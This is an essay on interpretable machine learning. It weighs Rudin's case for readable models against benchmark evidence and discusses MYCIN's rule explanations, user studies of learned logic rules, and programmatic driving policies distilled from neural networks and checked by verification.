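The essay is a reply to the statistician Leo Breiman, who pointed out in 2001 that many models often fit the same data equally well. He also believed that accurate models generally have to be complex, and called this the Occam dilemma. Rudin argues that the first observation undermines the second. Noise makes complex models do worse on new data, which pushes analysts towards simpler kinds of model. A larger share of these simpler models come close to the best. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024)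 calls this share the Rashomon ratio; in the example above it is 16/256, or about 6%. Semenova and colleagues calculated the ratio for decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), and found that it fell as the models became more complex.

Rudin also thinks that Breiman overlooked models of intermediate complexity. The simple models he considered were linear models and decision trees grown one split at a time, whereas she includes additive models and trees optimised as a whole. In 2001 Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman that Hoadley's additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin regards this result as the norm, though Breiman considered it an exception.

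The second condition is the weak point because it nearly assumes the conclusion. Anyone who doubts that a simple model will work on their data will also doubt that simple models can approximate the good complex ones. The argument is still a reason to look for a simple model. But *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among them for classification, so an analyst may have to try several.

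### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found a real drawback. They trained four kinds of black box (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) on 13 real datasets, then tested how much of each black box an explanation conveys by turning it back into a predictor.

For SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features, they plotted the SHAP values for each feature against the feature itself and averaged them into a curve. To predict a new case, they read one value off each curve and added these to a constant. They did not adjust the curves to fit the outcomes, so any success had to come from the explanation. Eight of the datasets have yes-or-no outcomes, for which an AUC can be calculated:

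| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Predictor rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Predictor rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Out of 100 pairs of cases with different outcomes, the black boxes would rank about 92 correctly and the additive model 90. Selbæk and Hammer accept that this doesn't settle the debate with Rudin, but they think it favours the black box, because its users keep the extra accuracy and learn nearly as much about the task from the explanation as they would from the additive model.

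Their first point seems right for these datasets, but the second is less convincing. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP accounts for only about 80% of the variation in the black box's predictions. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining advantage to interactions between features, which single-feature curves cannot show. The explanation therefore leaves out the source of the extra accuracy, and any dangerous pattern there would stay hidden. A doctor who found a mistake in a SHAP curve also couldn't correct the black box by redrawing the curve.

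The additive model in this comparison had no pairwise terms, so 0.017 may overstate how much performance is lost by using a readable model. But averaging four kinds of black box may understate how well the best one can do. Selbæk and Hammer also excluded tables in which more than 60% of the columns are yes-or-no features, because a curve fitted to only two values is no different from a straight line. The pneumonia data would probably have been excluded, since 28 of its 46 features (61%) appear to be yes-or-no.

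Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, included pairwise terms. On 24 real datasets, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used version of GA2M, had an average AUC of 0.9080. Two popular systems for boosted trees, LightGBM and XGBoost, scored 0.9094 and 0.9079. The EBM needed an average of 2,278 table entries to store its curves and heat maps, more than the 1,674 end points in XGBoost's trees, but a reader can follow it because each entry belongs to a plot of one or two features. Models with only about 130 to 140 parts scored around 0.900. On these datasets, making the model plottable barely affected AUC, while making it short lowered AUC by a little under 0.01.

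Using a very simple model can reduce predictive performance far more. On one of the seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression had a macro F1 score of 0.476 and a decision tree 0.844, compared with 0.942 for XGBoost. Macro F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives every class equal weight. On another dataset the three scores were much closer, at 0.782, 0.787 and 0.815.

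Black boxes have also improved. Rudin wrote in 2025 that the huge networks used for images and language "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. But *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 51 tables and found that pretrained networks excelled on the smaller ones. These networks are trained on many other tables, often artificial, and can then make predictions for a new one without further training. TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, as in chess, with a standard random forest set at 1,000. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported a rating of 1,676 for its pretrained network, which placed it eleventh out of 99 entries and implies that it would beat the random forest on about 98% of tables.

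Elo ratings measure how often a model wins but not by how much. One of Krishnamoorthy's short models lost to the EBM on 29 of 40 datasets, but the average difference in AUC was 0.014. The new networks make it harder to claim that all good methods perform alike on tabular data, but a hospital would still need to know how large the difference is on its own patients.

Most of these comparisons are also limited because they test models on data from the same source as the training data. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed how models perform when moved to a new hospital. Suppose a flexible model learns a straight-line part, which holds everywhere, plus a curved part g. If the true curved part in the new hospital is only 0.4g, the flexible model is off by 0.6g, while a linear model that ignores the curve is off by 0.4g. In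 this simple case, the linear model predicts better whenever less than half of the curved part carries over.

That would not have helped with asthma. Lin and colleagues note that a linear model has no protection when the relationship that changes is linear. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern as a single weight. It was safer than the network because the researchers could see and change that weight.

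### Why images and text are different

These results come from tables whose columns mean something to a doctor or a lender. A pixel has no fixed meaning, since it may belong to a chair in one photograph and a wall in the next. A reader would learn very little from a curve plotted for each pixel, and Rudin accepts that it makes no sense to look for a model that uses only a few pixels.

Rudin's argument from noise is also weaker here. Whether a patient survives depends partly on chance and on facts that nobody recorded, but a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. She expects a weaker Rashomon effect in such problems, and acknowledges that very complex networks dominate both image recognition and language.

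A noisy problem can also have meaningless inputs. Predicting deaths directly from chest X-rays, for example, would be noisy and would start from pixels. The pneumonia records included seven X-ray findings, such as a collapsed lung, but the additive model received these as named features. A model that started from the X-ray itself would have to extract those features, and the part that did so could be as hard to read as any other network.

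## MYCIN: a rule-based program whose rules did not explain enough

The pneumonia researchers recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they knew about intensive care, which the rule doesn't mention. Somebody without that knowledge could have read the rule, followed it correctly and seen nothing wrong. The builders of MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating infections, had met a similar problem at Stanford University in the 1970s. Medical experts had supplied its rules, and it could print in English the rules it was using, but this gave students little help.

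### WHY and HOW

A typical MYCIN rule looks like this:

IF the gram stain of the organism is negative AND its shape is round
THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is Neisseria

The gram stain is a laboratory dye test. The number, called a certainty factor, expresses how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

MYCIN works backwards from a goal, a method called backward chaining. To identify an organism, it looks up the rules for determining identity and checks their conditions. If it can't yet settle a condition, it makes that condition a new goal and looks up the rules for it. If no rule can help, as with the gram stain, it prompts the doctor for the answer.

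*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes part of a consultation that has reached the question of whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN displays the rule it is trying to apply, separating the conditions already established from the one it still needs. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also caught the infection outside hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes E. coli.

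When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one goal. It explains that it needs the family to identify the organism, and prints the rule that connects the two. The doctor then uses HOW to trace the reasoning in the other direction. When the doctor types HOW 1.3 to ask how the program established the condition about oxygen, MYCIN cites a rule that gave 0.8 for "with or without oxygen" and 0.2 for "only without". When the doctor types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

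MYCIN answers these commands using a tree that records every goal in the consultation and the rules the program tried for it. WHY moves up the tree and HOW moves down it. MYCIN translates a rule into English by filling in templates, one for each of the 60 building blocks of its rule language. The explanation is faithful as well as readable because no surrogate model is involved. *Explanation as a Topic* mentions a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations were the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice.

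### What the rules left out

William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and later built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He was puzzled almost from the start by the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline," which he quoted in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983). In 1975 he wrote an essay on why the rule was so hard to understand, as he recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993).

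Anyone can follow MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children, but nothing in the program records the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. Wallis and Shortliffe mention another such rule, which pairs two antibiotics without recording that they reinforce each other against a serious infection.

The missing reason matters when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows that the rule protects a child's teeth can still give a small child tetracycline if the infection might be fatal. Clancey also describes an outbreak of fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the valley where patients normally caught it. Freak winds had carried the organism to them. A doctor who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of this, but MYCIN had only the usual associations.

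When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or did so slowly and tentatively, so carelessness alone doesn't explain why the experts left the reasons out. Justifications also have no natural stopping point. Asking how the drug binds to bone soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thought that most people stop asking once an explanation reaches something familiar, and that few need to know why black teeth are undesirable.

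A second rule shows what else was missing:

IF the infection is meningitis
AND there is only circumstantial evidence about its cause
AND the meningitis is bacterial
AND the patient is over 17
AND the patient is an alcoholic
THEN the cause may be diplococcus (0.3) or E. coli (0.2)

MYCIN can show someone who meets this rule in a consultation what steps it took, by listing the rule's conditions and how it established each one. It does this well. But if they want to know why the rule is right, MYCIN can't tell them, because it has no record that alcoholics can inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry bacteria into the lungs, or that their defences against infection are weak.

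They may also want to know the strategy, or why the program considers things in this order. The age condition has no medical connection with diplococcus. The rule's author put it before the alcohol condition because children are unlikely to be alcoholics, so the program needn't ask the doctor whether a child is one. The rule also checks for meningitis before checking whether it is bacterial, because the experts worked from broad categories of disease to narrow ones. In logic, "A and B" means the same as "B and A", so a reader can't tell which orderings are deliberate.

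The order of MYCIN's questions was not always deliberate. In one consultation it asked about neurosurgery, then crowded living conditions, then alcohol, and several questions later about burns. The program was trying the relevant rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had typed them in, though a student might look for a plan behind the sequence.

### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

MYCIN did allow rules about the order in which to try other rules. For pelvic abscesses, one such rule put rules about enterobacteriaceae before rules about another group of bacteria. Clancey pointed out that this again left out the principle, which is to consider common causes first. His new version, NEOMYCIN, stored such principles separately. For example, one general rule is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them", and a separate classification of diseases lists the unusual causes of bacterial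 meningitis. The program could then state its strategy in terms that apply to any disease. Clancey needed many hours with the people who had written the old rules to sort them into this form.

He tried a different approach for the medical reasons behind the rules. A small program restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection, in which the organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The explanation about alcoholics and their lungs comes from this program. He decided against building these steps into the diagnostic rules because doctors can rarely confirm them one by one. More often they make the diagnosis first and infer from it how the organism got in.

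So the best justification of a rule may describe a process that the program never computes. The justification has to be true of the disease, and matching the program's steps does not show that it is. Clancey's example of a bad justification is the teaching that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helps students remember that low sugar in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but the rule still works and students still find the story useful.

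Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, took the justification from the process of writing the program. He compared ordinary expert systems to recipes, since a cook can bake a cake without knowing why it needs baking powder. His test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. The old version could describe its own code, for example by stating that it had set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75", but it couldn't explain why hypercalcemia, a high level of calcium in the blood, called for less digitalis.

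Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the advisor and keep a record of how it did so. It started from two bodies of knowledge:

- Facts about the heart. High calcium, low potassium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a fatal rhythm.
- General principles of treatment. If some finding adds to a dangerous effect of a drug, check for the finding, and reduce the dose if it is present.

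XPLAIN searched the facts for anything that fitted the principle and found calcium and potassium. It wrote code for each and stored the match with it. When a doctor asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could retrace the chain from potassium to the dangerous rhythm to the smaller dose. If the doctor then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity.

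This solution is elegant, but people must know the reasons beforehand and get them right. It would not have helped with the asthma rule, which an algorithm had found in patient records. A record of how that rule came about would show only that it fitted the data. XPLAIN also couldn't help users who misunderstood a question. One person testing the old advisor, for example, was unsure whether kidney function that was abnormal but unchanging counted as "stable".

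By 1993 Clancey valued recorded justifications less than he once had. He called them "post-hoc design rationales", which help later readers to see why someone wrote a rule and to improve it, but don't prove that the rule is correct.

### Do people understand learned rules?

Inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning that produces rules from examples and background facts. Its supporters often give readability as one of its advantages. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021), for instance, argues that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie had proposed a stricter standard, with three levels:

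- A weak learner makes better predictions as it receives more data.
- A strong learner also puts what it has learned into symbols.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches it to people, who then do better than they would by studying the data alone.

CORELS, which produced the three-rule list for re-arrest, is a strong learner. Whether it is also ultra-strong depends on how people perform with the list, which can't be determined from the rules alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point and adds that different scientists may need different explanations.

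*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported two experiments, the first documented test of Michie's highest level. In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in the logic language Prolog read short programs that defined family relations. The programs always called the relation "p", and for some students they also replaced "father" and "mother" with meaningless labels. The students answered seven questions about each program and tried to give the relation its usual name.

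| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Mean score (of 7) if named correctly | Mean score if named wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

"Ancestor" was the hardest, although its program has only four lines. An ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor, so the definition refers to itself. "Great-grandparent" took up to eight lines, but students found it easier. Simulatability therefore depends on more than length. Familiar labels also made the programs easier to understand. The link between naming a relation and scores is harder to interpret, because recognising the relation may help people answer the questions, or working through the questions may help them recognise it. Students told to think of a name first did no better.

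The second experiment disguised "grandparent" as a rule of an invented chemistry. Of 22 students who tried to work out the rule from examples, one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases, and 5.24 after seeing the rules the learning program had found. A separate group of 21 saw the rules straight away and scored 4.33, so practice cannot account for most of the gain.

This meets Michie's standard, though the comparison is generous because it sets people who had a correct rule against people who mostly had none. It also tests only whether students can carry out the steps. Because the chemistry was invented, there were no reasons behind its rules for students to learn, and such reasons were what Clancey was looking for.

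### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) turned to game strategy. They first tried to use learned rules to teach noughts and crosses to undergraduates, schoolchildren and online workers, but found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, so the researchers disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players claim territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three of the same resource.

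The main comparison covered 58 online workers with middling scores on a first test. Half studied nine practice positions with the correct moves marked. The other half also received explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had adapted from the learned rules. Everyone then chose moves in 15 positions that they could win in one, two or three moves.

For wins in one move, the explanations made no difference. For wins in two moves, the group with explanations did better (p = 0.028, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). The rule for these wins is short, and tells the player to choose a move that creates two open threats and leaves the opponent with none. For wins in three moves, the explanations made performance worse (p = 0.005). The rule for these wins requires a player to make one threat, imagine the opponent blocking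 it, and then find a move that makes two more.

Ai and colleagues concluded that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window", meaning that it is short enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem directly. The results fit this conclusion, but the experiment is not an independent test of the length limit, because they estimated that limit partly from what the same participants wrote about their strategies. A student sample, with two people in one group and seven in the other, was too small to be useful evidence.

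Breaking the material into parts may help people understand more of it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, found that people understood more when they learned concepts in order of increasing complexity, and that some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones.

In all this work, experts had to turn the learned rules into explanations by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, gave the job to large language models. The task was to find the one faulty part in a circuit, and people had to choose the first test to run. A good test splits the suspects evenly, and the score for each choice was based on

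H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is now the share of suspects in the smaller group. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four has H = 1, and one that separates a single suspect from the other seven has H = 0.54.

A learning program produced the strategy as logic programs, and the language models translated these into English. Three language models, two of which had helped write the English explanations, rated them higher than explanations that experts had written from templates in earlier studies. The researchers still had to check the new explanations, because some highly rated ones ignored the structure of the circuit.

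Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also read the machine-written explanations, and 42 also read short ones by experts. Everyone then worked on new circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through ordered lists. The three groups did not differ significantly on any task (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). Among the 56 people who had done well on their first trial, those who read the experts' explanations beat the self-taught by about one standard deviation on circuits, while those who read the machine-written ones did not. Ai and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. They suspect that the machine-written explanations were too long, which the models rating them did not penalise. The language models date from early 2025. Newer ones may well write better explanations, but a high rating from a language model would not be good evidence that they do.

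In each of these experiments, people studied correct rules. A doctor who reads the asthma rule, however, has to notice that it is wrong, and being able to apply it perfectly doesn't help with that. Rudin's case for readable models relies heavily on people catching such mistakes. Readable symbols let people see and change the steps, but to recognize that a step is mistaken, they need their own knowledge or reasons that somebody else has written down.

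## Driving policies: replacing a network with a program

MYCIN's rules came from experts and the asthma rule from patient records, but researchers can also derive a program from a neural network that already does the job well. They have often done this with policies, which are rules for choosing actions, such as how hard to accelerate a race car at each moment. Networks usually learn policies by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its weights to increase the reward.

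### A racing program

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a readable program to drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The car has 29 sensors, and the policy sets its acceleration and steering. Searching for such a program directly is difficult because a small change to the code can send the car into a wall, so the reward jumps about and gives the search little guidance. They therefore used a network as a guide:

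1. Train a network to drive by reinforcement learning.
2. Write a "sketch", which limits the programs the search may consider. Theirs allowed if-then-else choices between simple feedback formulas that engineers already use.
3. Let the network drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
4. Generate programs that imitate the network on these readings, try them on the track, and keep the one that earns the most reward.
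5. Let this program drive, and record what the network would have done in each situation the program gets into.
6. Generate variants of the program, giving priority to short ones, tune the numbers in each, and keep the variant whose actions are closest to the network's.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the reward stops improving.

Step 5 is needed because a program that drifts towards a wall meets situations that never came up on the network's lap. Without this step, the search did not find, in the twelve hours allowed, a program that could finish the race. Without the network, the search found only a slow program for the easier of two tracks and none for the harder one, Aalborg.

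This is the acceleration program for Aalborg, rewritten in words:

IF the car is within 0.001 of the centre line THEN target = 0.44 ELSE target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 × (target − engine speed)
 + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of target − engine speed)
 + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − engine speed)

Suppose the engine speed has been steady at 0.42. On the centre line, the formula gives 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10, or about 0.08, and the car speeds up. Off the centre line, it gives −0.08. If the engine speed is already rising, the last term is negative and reduces the acceleration. The program uses only two of the 29 sensors. A similar formula steers the car towards the centre.

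Anyone can follow these steps, but like MYCIN's rules, they come without reasons. It isn't obvious why the car should aim for a higher engine speed only when it is almost exactly in the middle of the road. The condition may not matter much, since programs without any if-statements were six seconds slower per lap on Aalborg and equally fast on the easier track.

The programs were slower than the network, by 13% on the easier track and 45% on Aalborg. But when Verma and colleagues tested both on four tracks not used in training, the programs always finished, while the network crashed every time. The programs were also more robust to faulty sensors. When the two sensors used by the programs failed half the time, the Aalborg program drove 1,477 metres before crashing, compared with 71 metres for the network.

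### Do programs generalise better, or just drive more slowly?

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs survived the new tracks because they drove slowly. The network's reward was roughly

β × forward speed − sideways speed − speed × distance from the centre line

with β = 1. They trained new networks with β = 0.5, which makes speed less attractive. The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds, with the original results for comparison. The cautious networks' times on unseen tracks come with the number that finished.

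| Track | Original network | Program | Cautious networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 0:54 | 1:02 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 (unseen) | crashed | 1:41 | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road (unseen) | crashed | 1:52 | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 1:50 | 2:39 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 (unseen) | crashed | 3:17 | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen (unseen) | crashed | 3:20 | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

So a network can generalise to these tracks, and on Ruudskogen the cautious ones were about half a minute faster than the program. However, 17 of the 30 cautious networks on the first track and 11 of the 15 on Aalborg never learned to complete a lap of their training track, and the table leaves them out. The experiment undermines the claim that networks can't generalise here, but it doesn't show that they do so reliably.

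Rajabpour and colleagues found something similar in Karel, a set of tasks for a robot on a grid. In earlier work, networks trained on small grids had mostly failed on grids of 100 × 100. Some of these networks saw the whole grid, while the programs they were compared with saw only the cells next to the robot. When the researchers gave a simple network the same narrow view and a record of its last action, it scored perfectly on the large grids in four of five tasks, while the programs had done so in only two.

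Networks did worse on other tasks. When the task was to leave a tight parking space, 2 of 30 programs succeeded from all 100 test positions and none of the 15 networks did, although the average success rates were close (16% and 18%). In a maze with few walls, networks rarely reached the goal even on the small training maps. A method that used a language model to write Python code found breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that works on maps of any size. The comparison is uneven, though, because breadth-first search assumes that the robot can jump between distant cells.

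The programs' advantage seems to have come largely from restrictions in their languages, such as fewer inputs or a limited choice of formulas, and researchers can often impose similar restrictions on networks. A fair test also needs a wide range of environments. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) introduced a benchmark that generates game levels at random and scores each program by its worst result, so that success on one level can't make up for failure on another.

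### VIPER: a tree that can be checked

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) replaced networks for a different reason, which was to prove that a policy was safe. Their method, VIPER, distils a network into a decision tree by training the tree to copy the network's choices. As in the racing method, VIPER has the current tree play the game and adds the situations the tree reaches to the training data, labelled with the network's choices.

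VIPER's main addition is to concentrate on situations where a mistake is costly. It gives each situation s the weight

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total future reward if the network plays on from s, and Q(s, a) is the total if the player first takes action a and the network then plays on. The minimum is over all available actions. In cart-pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, a wrong push matters little while the pole is upright but may end the game when it is about to fall. VIPER samples such critical situations more often when it trains the next tree. For a perfect score at the video game Pong, it needed a tree of 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for the same approach without the weights.

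Bastani and colleagues could then check three kinds of property:

- **Correctness.** In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, they asked whether a tree of 31 nodes could ever miss the ball. The tree takes a fixed action in each region of possible situations, and the ball moves in straight lines, so they could write the question as a set of linear inequalities and give it to an automatic solver.
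- **Robustness.** They calculated how far the readings could change before the full Pong tree chose a different action. This took under 3 seconds for each of five situations. A tool for checking networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.
- **Stability.** They tested whether a cart-pole controller would bring the system to rest near its goal. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it did so, despite their perfect scores, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. A tree copied from a conventional engineering controller passed, at least for small disturbances and an approximation of the physics.

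The correctness check showed that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball if the ball started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one node at the top of the tree, then proved that the repaired tree would never lose as long as the ball kept a minimum vertical speed.

The original network did not have this fault. It may have had others, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing. The tree is a new model, so neither its faults nor the proofs about it carry over to the network it was copied from. The same is true of the racing program. It finished a lap on E-Road and the network crashed there, so using the program to predict the network's driving would have given the wrong answer.

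These methods therefore follow Rudin's advice to use a readable model instead of explaining a network, which is the aim of attempts to translate a network exactly into code. Rudin objects that a surrogate must be wrong about the black box for some inputs, but this no longer matters once the surrogate drives in the network's place. The network is still useful for finding the program but isn't needed afterward.

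### How hard it is to answer a question about a model

Verma and colleagues proved that if the changes between the last six engine-speed readings add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration program changes its output by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. A reader can check this almost by hand. The last term of the formula can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or about 0.29, and the first by about 0.02. If the target switches between 0.40 and 0.44, that adds about 0.16, for a total of about 0.48. The researchers knew of no tool that could check their network in a reasonable time.

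In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of this difference. They treated an explanation as the answer to a question about one decision and studied how quickly the computation needed to answer it grows with the model's size. One of their questions is how few input values would have to change to flip the decision. Formally, given a model M, an input x of zeros and ones and a number k, is there an input y that differs from x in at most k places and has M(y) ≠ M(x)?

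A small decision tree might use four yes-or-no inputs to determine whether a car should brake. If the car is going fast towards a bend on a wet road, with no other car close ahead, the tree outputs "brake".

| Path through the tree | Decision | Inputs to change |
|---|---|---|
| bend, fast | brake | – |
| bend, not fast, wet | brake | – |
| bend, not fast, dry | don't brake | 2 (fast, wet) |
| no bend, car close, fast | brake | – |
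| no bend, car close, not fast | don't brake | 3 (bend, car close, fast) |
| no bend, no car close | don't brake | 1 (bend) |

For each path that ends in the opposite decision, one can count the conditions that the current input breaks, then take the smallest count. Here the smallest count is one, since the car wouldn't brake if there were no bend. A tree with twice as many paths takes about twice as long to check.

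A network has no such list of paths. One could try all 16 combinations of four binary inputs, but 100 inputs have about 10^30. Faster methods work for some networks, but Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for networks in general, so no method is fast for all of them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

They analysed two other questions. The first is which sets of inputs are sufficient reasons, meaning that their values settle the decision whatever the other inputs are. In the example, "bend" and "fast" are sufficient together, and no single input is. The second is how many situations lead to a given decision. The tree above brakes in 8 of the 16 possible situations, the sum of those covered by each "brake" path (4 + 2 + 2).

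| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that flip the decision | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | harder still |
| Number of inputs with a given decision | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The linear model here compares its weighted sum with a threshold. #P-complete problems are counting problems thought to be at least as hard as NP-complete ones. Networks are never easier to explain than linear models or trees, but which of those two is easier depends on the question. For a linear model, the smallest sufficient reason consists of the inputs that most support the decision, so sorting the inputs is enough to find it. In a tree, the same input may matter on one path and not on another, so the best combination is hard to find. Counting is easy for a tree because its paths don't overlap,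 but it is as hard for a linear model as for a network because a linear model can reach its threshold in a huge number of ways.

These worst-case results measure time against the size of the model, which can favor trees. A tree that tests whether an odd number of 20 inputs are on needs 2^20 paths, or about a million, while a network of the kind described earlier for parity needs 20 hidden units. A method that is fast for the size of the tree may therefore still be slow for the task. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the right definition of interpretability, and a computer can answer their questions about a tree far too large for anyone to read.

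Later work applied the same approach to other cases. *Hard to Explain* (2024) covered explanations that consider only realistic inputs, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) covered combinations of several models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covered additive models like the one for pneumonia.

### Are the programs readable?

Verma and colleagues wrote that experiments cannot easily demonstrate interpretability. They described their programs as compact and human-readable by construction, and printed several of them. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023), Bashir, Bowling and Lelis pointed out that this was common practice and that nobody had systematically evaluated how readable such policies are. Being a program doesn't make a policy readable, since a neural network is also a program.

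LINT, a proposed measure of interpretability, uses three copies of a language model (GPT-4 in the tests). One copy explains the program in everyday English, another checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon, and the third tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. The score is how closely the rebuilt program's behaviour matches the original's, taking the best of five attempts.

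Bashir and colleagues first tried LINT on ten short programs for tasks such as computing factorials and listing primes. The plain versions all scored 1, and versions from a contest for deliberately unreadable code all scored 0. This is a weak test, because a language model can write a factorial program from the word "factorial" alone.

Their test on policies for a strategy game is more informative. The rebuilt versions of 20 machine-written policies chose the same action as the originals in 94% of situations. When Bashir and colleagues added useless lines to each program, agreement fell to 87% with 10 lines and 73% with 23. A policy picked at random from the same collection also agreed 73% of the time, so by then the explanations conveyed almost nothing specific to the program.

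LINT therefore responds to clutter, but it measures what GPT-4 could interpret. Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may have more knowledge of a game than the people meant to learn from the program, and they still regard user studies as the gold standard. Newer models can probably interpret more cluttered programs than GPT-4 could, so LINT scores based on them would be an even poorer guide to what people find readable.

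User studies have been slow to arrive. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, learned programs that schedule factory jobs by switching between standard rules. On the largest test problems their schedules were 1.0% longer than the best known, compared with 7.1% for a network choosing among the same rules. One program starts with this condition:

IF 1.00 + 0.79 × (imbalance between machines) − 0.84 × (share of machines free) + 1.20 × (share of operations available) − 0.84 × (imbalance between jobs) − 1.84 × (spread of operation times) > 0
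THEN pick the job with the most work remaining

The rule is easy to calculate but hard to put into words. Hu and colleagues explain that the program picks this rule when many operations are available and their lengths are similar, but their explanation leaves out three of the five inputs. They also had a language model explain the program, and left studies with people to future work. The experiments with logic programs described earlier suggest that such studies could have surprising results.

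### Harder tasks and longer programs

The size of VIPER's trees depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 |
| Pong | 769 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 |

Nobody could run the last of these by hand, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER's deep trees for not being simulatable. The algorithm may be part of the problem, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. Hu and colleagues limited their programs to a depth of four because people struggle with large ones, and accepted that deeper programs might perform better.

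Rules can multiply in the same way. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) trained a network whose units behave approximately like the logical operations "and" and "or", then converted the network into a logic program that closely approximates it. If the policy is probabilistic, the program may need a separate rule for every combination of "and" units being on or off, so ten "and" units can produce up to 1,024 rules.

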